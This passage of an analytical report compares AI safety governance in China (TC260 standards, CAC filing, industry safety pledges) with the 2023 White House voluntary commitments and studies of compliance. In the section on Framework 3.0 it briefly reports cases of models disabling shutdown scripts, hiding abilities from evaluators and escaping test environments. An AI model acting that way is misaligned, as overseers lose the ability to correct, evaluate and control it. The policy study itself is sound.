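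A developer that trains or modifies its own model therefore sends regulators its assessment, keyword list, test questions, refusal banks and annotation rules. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the process takes three to six months and includes a review by the provincial office of the CAC and two rounds at the national level. A company that only connects its app to a model already on file can use an easier route, called registration, which the provincial office handles alone in two to three months.

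Scholars have disagreed about whether China's filing process for generative AI amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes two of them. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers' observation that many AI firms now only had to register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan found that regulators had begun to treat the process more like licensing. Part of the confusion comes from an older registry for algorithms, which ChinaTalk describes as largely a formality. The newer filing for generative AI is much harder, and officials test the model themselves over several rounds.

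For a company with its own model, that is much like a licence. The company could in theory show that its service is safe by some other method, but it would have to persuade officials who work from the standard, while its competitors launched their services.

### The working group and the new framework

In March 2026 TC260 set up a separate working group on AI security, WG9. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) counts 89 member organizations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models. According to AI Safety in China, the four vice-chairs come from state bodies, including the national cybersecurity emergency centre and the police ministry's research institute.

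Foreign companies can now learn about rules in advance and argue about them, but committee membership is weak evidence that they are committed to safety. SESEC advises European companies to stay involved because the new rules will affect their access to the Chinese market, which is a sensible reason to join a committee whatever a company thinks of the committee's standards.

WG9 is also working on standards that would be formally mandatory. At its first meeting, members discussed one for chatbots that imitate human companions and another for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer or phone with little supervision. The CAC proposed the agent standard, and the state-owned operator China Mobile is leading the drafting. The agent standard would require human intervention in high-risk operations, logs, monitoring and an emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that nobody had clearly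 defined an agent, that the technology was immature, and that binding rules might hold back innovation. How the final text deals with these objections will be better evidence of companies' influence than the membership list.

TC260 also publishes a broader framework each year on AI risks and how to address them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes these updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding laws. Companies again helped to prepare the latest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which was published in September under the CAC's guidance.

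The framework gives much more weight to loss of control than the 2025 standard does. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It calls for keeping AI under human control and for research into shared principles on catastrophic risks. An appendix covers managing agents.

No company has to follow Framework 3.0. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes it as guidance that regulators can nevertheless use as a standard for assessing companies. The 2024 technical document also began as guidance that regulators used, and its tests became part of the filing process. Framework 3.0 is harder to use this way because its principles about human control don't include a score that a model must reach.

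### Do companies follow the rules?

Companies do file their generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* records 302 services on file at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) gives the official total of 346 at the end of March 2025. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* reports that the total had reached 988 by June 30, 2026, and that another 598 apps had taken the easier route.

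These totals show that companies find the process worth completing, but they don't measure how companies behave afterwards. They also exclude companies that gave up, failed or launched without filing. Without knowing how many failed, we can't tell whether the 988 successes reflect good conduct or an easy test.

Some enforcement happens after launch. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included unregistered services and apps that produce fake nude images. In June it reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal content. The campaign shows that the threat of exclusion is real, but also that thousands of products had broken the rules despite it. Many of these were probably small apps whose makers had never taken part in a standards committee.

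In the introduction to its 2026 translation, CSET doubts that companies follow the stricter clauses, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly. A company that releases a new version every few weeks has little time to check the consent behind every piece of personal data, and users can't see whether it did. CSET cites no inspection records, so its doubt is an informed guess based on companies' incentives. The guess is harder to check because TC260 often delays publishing the full text of new standards for months (CSET, 2025), and until then outsiders can't compare a company's conduct with the rules.

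### Testing models against the law

An outside test of how well models understand legal requirements provides some more direct evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, wrote 4,435 questions based on Chinese and EU law, had legal experts review them, and put them to 24 models. The questions hide a legal problem behind coded language, split it into innocent-looking steps, or make it depend on the situation. In one type, a user asks a financial assistant for definite investment advice that only qualified people may legally give. Covering the required points counts for 60% of an answer's score, and avoiding prohibited content counts for 40%. Three legal experts answered a 2% sample of the questions for comparison.

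The results happen to include four Chinese companies, each with a different record of participation in the TC260 texts. The values and fairness columns below show averages across the three kinds of question.

| Model | Developer's name among the drafters | Overall | Values | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | Neither text | 56 | 77 | 34 |
| Qwen 3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 2024 and 2025 | 55 | 71 | 34 |
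| GLM 5.2 (Zhipu) | 2024 only | 53 | 71 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 2025 only | 33 | 62 | 12 |
| GPT 5.5 (OpenAI) | Neither text | 79 | 83 | 73 |
| Legal experts | – | 73 | 60 | 73 |

These results show no sign that helping to write the standard made companies build more law-abiding models. If it had, Alibaba should have done better than Moonshot, and DeepSeek should not have come last. But one model from each of four companies is far too little evidence to rule out an effect. Differences in the models' general ability could easily hide one, and Moonshot may have commented on drafts or joined the trials without being listed.

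China's content rules probably don't explain why the Chinese models score much better on values than on fairness. GPT 5.5 scores higher on values than any of the four Chinese models, even though OpenAI doesn't offer its models to the Chinese public. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn general ethical principles from their training data, while fairness depends more on specific legal rules that developers haven't trained them to apply.

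The test also measures whether a model recognizes a legal risk, which is little evidence of whether the service is legal. Chinese chatbots usually have filters around the model that block certain questions and answers, so a weak model behind a strict filter could pass the CAC's tests and still do badly on this one.

### Strong checks on content, weaker ones on severe risks

China's content controls share nearly all the conditions that made self-regulation work in the American nuclear industry. Someone outside the company examines the product, and a company that fails can lose its market. Political content is also unusually easy to check after launch, because an official, a journalist or a user can ask about a banned subject and record the answer.

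The checks for severe risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping human control, are less thorough. The 2024 document mentioned these risks but set no test or passing score for them. AI Safety in China notes that the draft national standard dropped the reference and that it was never restored. It doesn't say who wanted the reference removed. Companies may have objected, or the drafters may have decided that a vague warning didn't belong in a standard made up of measurable requirements.

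Adding those risks to the existing question bank wouldn't be enough. Suppose 50 of a developer's 2,000 questions are about biological weapons, and its model gives dangerous help on all 50 but answers the rest acceptably. Its pass rate would be 97.5%, well above the 90% threshold. A refusal test would be stricter, but a 5% failure rate is much less tolerable for instructions that could kill thousands of people than for rude jokes. An agent that behaves well in conversation may still do something dangerous once it has access to a computer.

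In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. Its first results of the year covered agents on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, which is roughly what one would expect if companies had prepared for content tests. AI Safety in China points out that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and that CAICT has usually published results without naming the models. Companies that do badly therefore don't lose their registration or damage their reputation.

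Other evidence is consistent with Chinese companies focusing on what the regulator checks, as companies elsewhere do. According to AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that people in the Chinese industry are still mostly concerned with matters such as chip restrictions, filing and content compliance.

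More participation won't necessarily correct this. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that an institute under the industry ministry invited companies in July 2026 to help build a new benchmark. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the 2025 standard, which the institute also helped draft. The six areas it will measure include fairness, privacy and resistance to manipulation, but none is specifically about weapons or loss of control. Companies can help make such a test more accurate without anyone asking whether it covers the most serious dangers. Some companies have made separate promises about those dangers through China's AI industry alliance, but no filing depends on these promises.

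### Participation or the threat of exclusion?

The threat of exclusion is enough to explain why companies comply with content controls. A public chatbot can't legally launch without the filing, whether or not its developer helped draft TC260's standard. Participation seems to have had more influence on what the rules require. Companies and experts probably got rid of a required guarantee that nobody could give and a restriction on foreign open models. Those changes may partly explain why a company later passes an assessment, but they help all its competitors too.

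The engineers on the drafting group may still have learned something from the work or come to believe in some of it. An engineer who spent two years arguing about how to test for privacy violations may well have changed how a team works. But the company would have had to run the tests anyway, so its filing looks the same whether or not that happened.

Evidence from outside the filing system could separate the two explanations. The 2023 measures don't apply to services that a company offers only abroad or uses only internally, so a company that acts from fear of exclusion has no reason to run the same tests on those services. Tests for privacy, discrimination and help with crime would be a better comparison than tests for political content, because those problems matter everywhere, while few companies would want to apply Chinese censorship to foreign customers. If companies on the drafting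 lists kept up these tests abroad more often than similar companies not on the lists, participation would be a more plausible explanation.

A company's records after filing would also help. The standard calls for weekly updates to the keyword list and monthly updates to the question banks. A company that cares only about registration will do a lot of work on these files just before submitting them, then stop updating them. The dates on successive versions would show this. DeepSeek's would be especially interesting because it joined the drafters between the 2024 document and the 2025 standard. If its update routine changed and Moonshot's didn't, that would be worth investigating, though DeepSeek also became world-famous in early 2025 and had other reasons to be careful.

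The best evidence would come from repeating the Vietnam experiment with some of China's hundreds of smaller AI providers. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 registry records and found that private companies, rather than the state, drive development. TC260 could divide some of the smaller providers into the same three groups, use its agent standard as the draft rule, and apply the same penalties to everyone. Months after the providers filed, testers could try their agents without warning on dangerous tasks the standard covers and some it doesn't mention.

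## The safety commitments of China's AI industry alliance

Chinese AI companies have also made safety promises that don't affect whether they can register a chatbot. In December 2024, 17 of them signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. The commitments carry no penalties. If the companies keep them, it can't be because they fear being shut out of the market, although it might be because they want to please the government.

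### An alliance with a ministry behind it

The alliance, AIIA, is a large industry body with close ties to the state. SESEC (2026) counts 1,439 member organizations and 45 working groups. A former vice minister of industry chairs its strategic committee, and a serving ministry official called for stronger industry self-regulation at the alliance's February 2026 meeting. CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, is the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president is also the alliance's secretary-general.

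CAICT drafted the commitments and collected the signatures, according to its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. Companies usually have a large say in the wording of a voluntary pledge, but here they may have done little more than sign. CAICT does not say whether any company asked for changes.

Companies had reasons to sign that were unrelated to safety. Singer (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that AIIA's projects have often come before regulation. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and an industry pledge that became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that knew this might sign to get an early look at the next rule or to stay on good terms with the people writing it.

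Companies could apparently refuse to join, at least for a while, since Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, was not among the first 17. But perhaps nobody asked it, and it may be one of the five companies that joined later, by January 2026.

### What the companies promised

Each company makes six commitments. It promises to appoint someone responsible for AI safety and set up a specialized team, to test models for dangerous behaviour before releasing or updating them, and to protect its training data and its users' data. It also promises to secure its computer systems, publish its models' limitations and its safety measures, and research the risks of newer technologies such as AI agents and robots.

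The commitments let each company set its own "realistic safety risk baselines" and do not require it to say what test result would make it delay or cancel a release. Singer contrasts this with the Seoul commitments, an international pledge made earlier in 2024, which centre on such limits. Singer suggests that these limits may have looked too restrictive while the Chinese government was trying to reassure technology companies after an earlier crackdown. The Chinese commitments cover data security and open models in more detail than the Seoul ones.

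A second version appeared in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Chinese research bodies had launched the association that February as their country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists eight founding members, all universities, state-backed laboratories or think tanks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, describe its main job as representing China abroad. The association does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

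The new version, which Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) reproduces in Chinese and English, added a seventh commitment on international cooperation and public education. It also rewrote the sixth, which now asks companies to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk settings. The rewrite dropped a 2024 commitment to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, so the usual description of the change as an extension to frontier risks is only partly true.

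### Did DeepSeek pull out?

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round of commitments, which some readers took to mean that the company had withdrawn. A critic replied that the July text was only a plan for future work, that no company had yet had the chance to sign it, and that DeepSeek had just reported on how it was carrying out the original pledge.

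The published text mostly supports the critic. Its preamble says that CnAISDA's members are making the promises, but it lists no companies, so Alibaba and Tencent are missing as well as DeepSeek. CAICT said it would next work with signatory companies to put the text into practice. AI Frontiers does not name any company that signed the new version. The critic goes too far in calling the text only a plan, since its preamble adopts the commitments as a "code of conduct". But there is no good evidence that DeepSeek withdrew from anything.

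In early February 2026, 13 companies signed a further set of AIIA commitments on the safety of AI agents. AI Safety in China gives the number of companies but not their names or the terms. The pledge came just as OpenClaw, an agent that spread rapidly in China, was starting to alarm the authorities. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued its first warning about OpenClaw on February 5, and the cybersecurity emergency centre and the Ministry of State Security followed in March. AIIA had already worked on agent safety, so the companies weren't simply reacting to the alarm over OpenClaw. Afterwards, AIIA began collecting good practices from the cloud providers that host such agents and testing their security.

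### What the companies reported

CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report on their safety teams and test datasets by March 15, 2025. It also encouraged them to share how they assess risks, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as models. By July, 18 companies had published something. CAICT counts 43 practices across the six commitments, including team structures, testing methods and emergency procedures. That is fewer than three per company, but CAICT calls them typical examples, so the companies may have done more.

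The CAICT report describes some of the signatories' work in more detail. Tencent built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for known security holes. iFlytek audits its training platform and tries to break into it, looking for flaws that would let outsiders use its models without permission. Ant Group added filters to its financial assistant that are meant to detect users' real intentions, and China Mobile wrote internal guidelines on AI risks.

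This engineering is useful, but most of it protects the company that does it. A developer whose servers are easy to hack loses its own data first. American chemical companies seem to have followed their safety code more closely than their pollution code for the same reason.

The report's examples of managing severe risks come from Western organizations. It cites OpenAI for setting risk levels that block a release, and Anthropic, OpenAI and others for testing whether models deceive their developers. Chinese companies may do such work without publishing it. But CAICT wrote the pledge and had an interest in showing that it worked, and it thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for helping with the report. If any of them had a good example, the report would probably have included it.

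Nobody outside the companies had verified the disclosures. CAICT hopes that future testing and work with third parties will confirm that they are true. Responsible Care was in a similar position before 2005, when its members still vouched for their own compliance.

CAICT is franker about conditions inside the companies. It says safety usually belongs to one business department, even though managing an AI system also involves engineers, lawyers and computer security staff. Its heading for this problem translates roughly as "small departments struggle to move large groups". Western studies of ethics and privacy staff found a similar problem.

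### What outsiders measured

CAICT's own tests are some of the best evidence about the signatories' models. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, three companies that had promised to test their models before release. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium risk and the other four lower. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models refused fewer than 40% of the more sophisticated malicious requests.

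These results don't prove that the companies skipped their tests. The companies may have run the tests and released the models anyway, and some of the models may be older than the pledge. The public also can't tell which company did worst, because CAICT anonymizes most of its results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out.

Concordia AI runs an independent monitor that gives each model a risk index for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, an early set of results, compares models released over a year. The highest index recorded rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. The cyberattack indices for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba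 and MiniMax, all signatories, rose early and then fell.

In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The later figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones, because Concordia relaunched the monitor as version 2.0 in July. An index can also rise without developers becoming careless, because a more capable model is more dangerous behind the same safeguards.

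Two signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have a poor record on transparency, one of the six promises. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using what the companies had published. DeepSeek failed, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. DeepSeek's grade is hard to reconcile with a promise to publish information. The institute also sent each company a survey, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the four that did not reply. This is weaker evidence, because the pledge doesn't require them to reply and a Chinese company may see little reason to answer an American campaign group.

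### New departments and slower releases

Some companies have changed what they do. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) reports that in August 2026 ByteDance created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Douyin and the company's main model-building team. This could help solve the problem of small departments. However, the new unit grew out of a data team, and its reported work is mostly finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Having "safety" in its name doesn't show that it can stop a release.

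The pledge may not have been the reason for ByteDance's department either. ByteDance's cloud company had signed it 20 months earlier. But Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that in April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies ordered companies to set up AI ethics committees to review their projects. The order doesn't call for a department like ByteDance's, but it gave every large developer a reason to reorganize its safety staff.

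Holding back a product costs a developer more than creating a department. Concordia reported in September 2026 that Zhipu was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and in October that Moonshot had curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems before everyone has the model, but also gives competitors time to catch up. Zhipu may have staged its release as much because of export controls as for safety, since Chinese officials had been considering controls on advanced models since at least July and had introduced some by the end of October.

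### A compliance duty or a growing capability?

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects visitors' differing impressions of the 2026 World AI Conference. Graylin reports that China's leading labs generally treat safety as a legal obligation, not a research priority. Developers follow the government's rules but already find them burdensome, and loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions make matters worse, because a lab short of computing power will test less thoroughly. That may be true, but Chinese labs also have a reason to make this argument, since they want the restrictions lifted.

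Triolo thought China's safety community had matured a great deal in a year. In this account, China has no single safety institute because it is building a network, in which Shanghai develops much of the testing technology and Beijing works out which risks to test for. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models itself, so its staff know how to examine one from the inside, and its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of tests on Chinese and foreign models. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia published a detailed framework for managing severe risks, along with test results for models from several countries. The tests used software from Britain's AI Security Institute and covered subjects Chinese evaluators had rarely tested, such as strategic deception.

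The two accounts are compatible, because Graylin is mostly describing companies and Triolo is mostly describing state-backed institutions. The Shanghai laboratory was not among the first 17 signatories, so its work is poor evidence that the pledge changed anyone's conduct. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them. The laboratory also builds competing models, which gives the companies a reason to refuse it access.

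China's binding rules mostly require checks on content, and the pledge could have led the labs to pay more attention to other risks. If Graylin's contacts are representative, this had not happened 19 months after the signing.

### How the pledges do on the five tests

There is almost no evidence of what the signatories do when nobody is checking. This evidence would be unusually easy to collect, because many of them publish their models for anyone to download. A tester can examine such a model without permission, and the developer may never know. CAICT's coding tests are the closest available evidence, and they would be far more useful if CAICT named the companies.

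Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 is the strongest candidate for an example of a company complying with the commitments at a financial cost. Whether it is one depends on why Zhipu staged the release, which the company's own records might show.

Concordia found that protection against misuse improved while protection against loss of control did not, but the pledge probably had little to do with this. The same pattern would also appear if companies did only what the 2025 version mentions. However, the monitor also covers American models, whose developers never signed, and misuse is easier to work on because a filter can catch many dangerous requests.

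Political pressure has not faded, so nobody can tell whether companies would keep their promises without it. Xi Jinping spoke at the Shanghai conference for the first time in 2026 and made safety one of the main themes. But officials have paid uneven attention to particular risks. In 2025, the first full year after the signing, CAICT's published tests covered less than in 2024, dealing only with invented facts and the security of coding models. Its main safety report that November did not discuss biological or chemical weapons, although CAICT's president had publicly stressed those risks.

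It is hard to compare signatories with outsiders because most of China's leading developers signed at the start. Moonshot is the obvious exception. It restricted cyberattacks although it was not among the original signatories, and its model did better than those of three signatories, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek, on the legal test described in the previous section. Another option is to study the five companies that signed later. If their models became safer soon after they joined, while those of the original signatories and of companies that never joined did not, that would be some evidence that the pledge helped. CAICT knows when each of the five signed and may have test results from before and after.

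The evidence for legitimation is much stronger. CAICT said that foreign participants at the 2025 conference greatly admired China's voluntary commitments. China Daily later noted that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, had highlighted the 17 companies' pledge. The companies and the government gained this recognition while CAICT still described verification as future work.

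## The 2023 White House commitments

American companies signed a similar pledge 17 months before Chinese companies did. They joined in three rounds, and researchers later scored every signatory against the same checklist, so there is more to compare than in China.

### How the text came about

On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to:

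1. attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, with help from outside experts (red-teaming)
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
3. protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a model
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help users recognize AI-generated audio and images
6. publish each new model's abilities, limitations and safety tests
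7. research social risks such as discrimination
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

According to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, administration officials drew up the terms in consultation with technology leaders. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that officials also consulted other governments, including those of Brazil, India and Israel. Neither article includes details of which company asked for what.

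Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies that joined in September signed a different text from the July signatories. In the July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Few of the new signatories were likely to build such a model, so the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Companies also now had to test for particular dangers only "where relevant", and to share information only as far as their contracts and privacy law allowed. The new signatories may have asked for these changes, or officials may have anticipated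 their objections.

Both versions left out the hardest decisions. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that companies did not promise to act on the results of red-teaming, for example by holding back a model that did badly. The companies also set no rule for when to let the public download a model's weights, a question on which Meta and most of the others disagreed. The watermarking promise did not cover AI-generated text.

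Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). But experts told the New York Times that the companies' practices already reflected the commitments, according to *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The report called the terms largely the "lowest common denominator" and noted that companies would want to guard their models' code and data anyway. It also gave forestalling or shaping legislation as a motive for signing. Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school, also thought the companies were probably already keeping some of the promises.

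### Turning promises into points

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. It scores all 16 companies on what they had published themselves by the end of 2024, and ignores leaks, news reports and outside tests. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, not just that it intended to.

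Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two researchers agreed 76% of the time. They would have agreed about half the time if they had assigned points at random at the same overall rate, so applying the indicators took a good deal of judgment.

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30. The table compares it with Inflection, which signed on the same day and got 11.

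| Commitment | Points available | OpenAI | Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Weight security | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Watermarking | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Help with society's problems | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 11 |

OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming because its report on the o1 model described internal and external tests covering every danger on the White House's list. It earned two points for weight security by describing a secure research environment and a system that controls which employees can reach the weights, but missed the third because the researchers found no sign of a programme to detect insider threats. It lost two points on public reporting because it listed prohibited uses of its models but not appropriate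 ones, and described o1's limitations incompletely. It had a safety committee, but the researchers found no evidence of an empowered trust and safety team. The last point it missed was for helping citizens understand AI, which no company earned.

Inflection had also commissioned outside red-teaming but published too little about it to get a point. It received its four watermarking points by default because its main models did not produce audio or images.

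### Which promises the companies kept

Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83.3% for OpenAI to 13.3% for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off. Watermarking scored highest, at 92%, but half the companies got those points by default, as Inflection did. Without watermarking, the overall average falls to 47%.

The companies scored lowest on model weight security. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The higher figure includes three points that Palantir received by default because it does not develop frontier models. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned any points here based on evidence.

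Rewards for reporting flaws came next, at 34%, but this figure understates compliance. Companies could keep the commitment by either setting up new rewards or adding AI to an existing programme, whereas the researchers gave a point for each. Google got one point out of two for adding AI to its existing programme, although that was all it had promised to do. If either step is enough, half the companies kept this promise.

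### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Officials consulted technology leaders before the first announcement, while the later companies joined an existing pledge, so the comparison is a rough test of participation. The first group had about two months longer to publish its evidence, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 24 percentage points.

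Grouping the published scores by round shows where the gap comes from.

| Commitment | All 16 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| Research on social risks | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| Weight security | 23% | 38% | 13% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Help with society's problems | 35% | 43% | 33% |
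| Watermarking | 92% | 100% | 97% |

The first group may have done better because the promises suited its business. Red-teaming a model for help with biological weapons makes much more sense for OpenAI than for Palantir, which mostly builds software around other companies' models. The table partly supports this explanation, because the gap is small for commitments any technology company could keep, such as funding AI education. But the first group also did much better on research into social risks, which includes protecting children and privacy, and Adobe or Salesforce could have done that as easily as Amazon. Wang and colleagues recommend writing different commitments for different kinds of company.

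Another explanation is that the first group had promised things it was already doing. Some of the points can't be an effect of signing. The researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the announcement. OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023. Two of Meta's 20 points, for a climate partnership and a free course on deep learning, are based on documents from 2022. Wang and colleagues published the source for every score, so someone could date each practice and count only those that began after the company signed.

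The early signatories may also have been more careful before they signed, which would be a selection effect. Wang and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation, suggesting that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. But they had no scores from before July 2023 and scored no company that never signed, such as Elon Musk's xAI, so they can't tell whether participation made companies more careful.

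Inflection provides a small piece of evidence against the idea that participation improves compliance. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, proposed that the United States make the commitments compulsory for anyone using Nvidia's chips (Fortune, 2023). Yet Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the September group and below Cohere (43%), another start-up that builds language models. But Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, which left few people to keep the commitments or report on them.

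### The Frontier Model Forum

By the end of 2024, the Frontier Model Forum had six members, which were all the companies in the first group except Inflection. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched this industry association five days after the White House announcement to develop and share safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

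A little of that gap is circular, because the researchers used membership itself as evidence for two of the indicators. Members got one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Leaving out these two indicators for every company reduces the gap from 34 percentage points to 30.

The forum may have helped its members keep their promises. It publishes technical reports partly for that purpose, and professional norms might spread through its meetings of safety staff from rival companies. The four founders also scored higher (73% to 83%) than the two companies that joined later (67% each), but this may be because the companies that cared most about safety founded the forum. Earlier scores for Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, would help test this. A jump after they joined, with no similar jump among the founders,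 would suggest that membership mattered.

### Acting without publishing, and publishing without acting

Of the eight commitments, only public reporting required companies to tell the public what they had done. A company could guard its weights well and still get no points because it kept its defences secret from potential thieves. The low score for weight security therefore shows that the public has little evidence of good security, not that security is bad. A missing public report is stronger evidence of non-compliance, because companies had promised to publish one. Only Anthropic earned all seven points for public reporting.

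The method can also score companies too highly. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a helpful step even if something else it did undermined that step. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, drew on outside critics. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded people for reporting some flaws but not for finding ways to make a model help with misuse. He also said that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI, the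 highest-scoring company, a point for including them. One of these accounts is wrong unless OpenAI changed the programme in the second half of 2024.

Transformer also repeats a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a single week. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The scoring method could not reflect this because it excluded news reports and assessed a later model, o1. OpenAI could earn all three red-teaming points whether or not bad results would have led its managers to delay a launch.

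### After the change of administration

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments. Companies had said they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have since passed laws on frontier models. The commitments don't specify whether a state law is enough to end them.

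The scores stop three weeks before Trump took office, so they can't show which practices continued under him. Government testing did continue, and more companies agreed to it. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). xAI had never signed the 2023 commitments, so they are a poor explanation for its decision.

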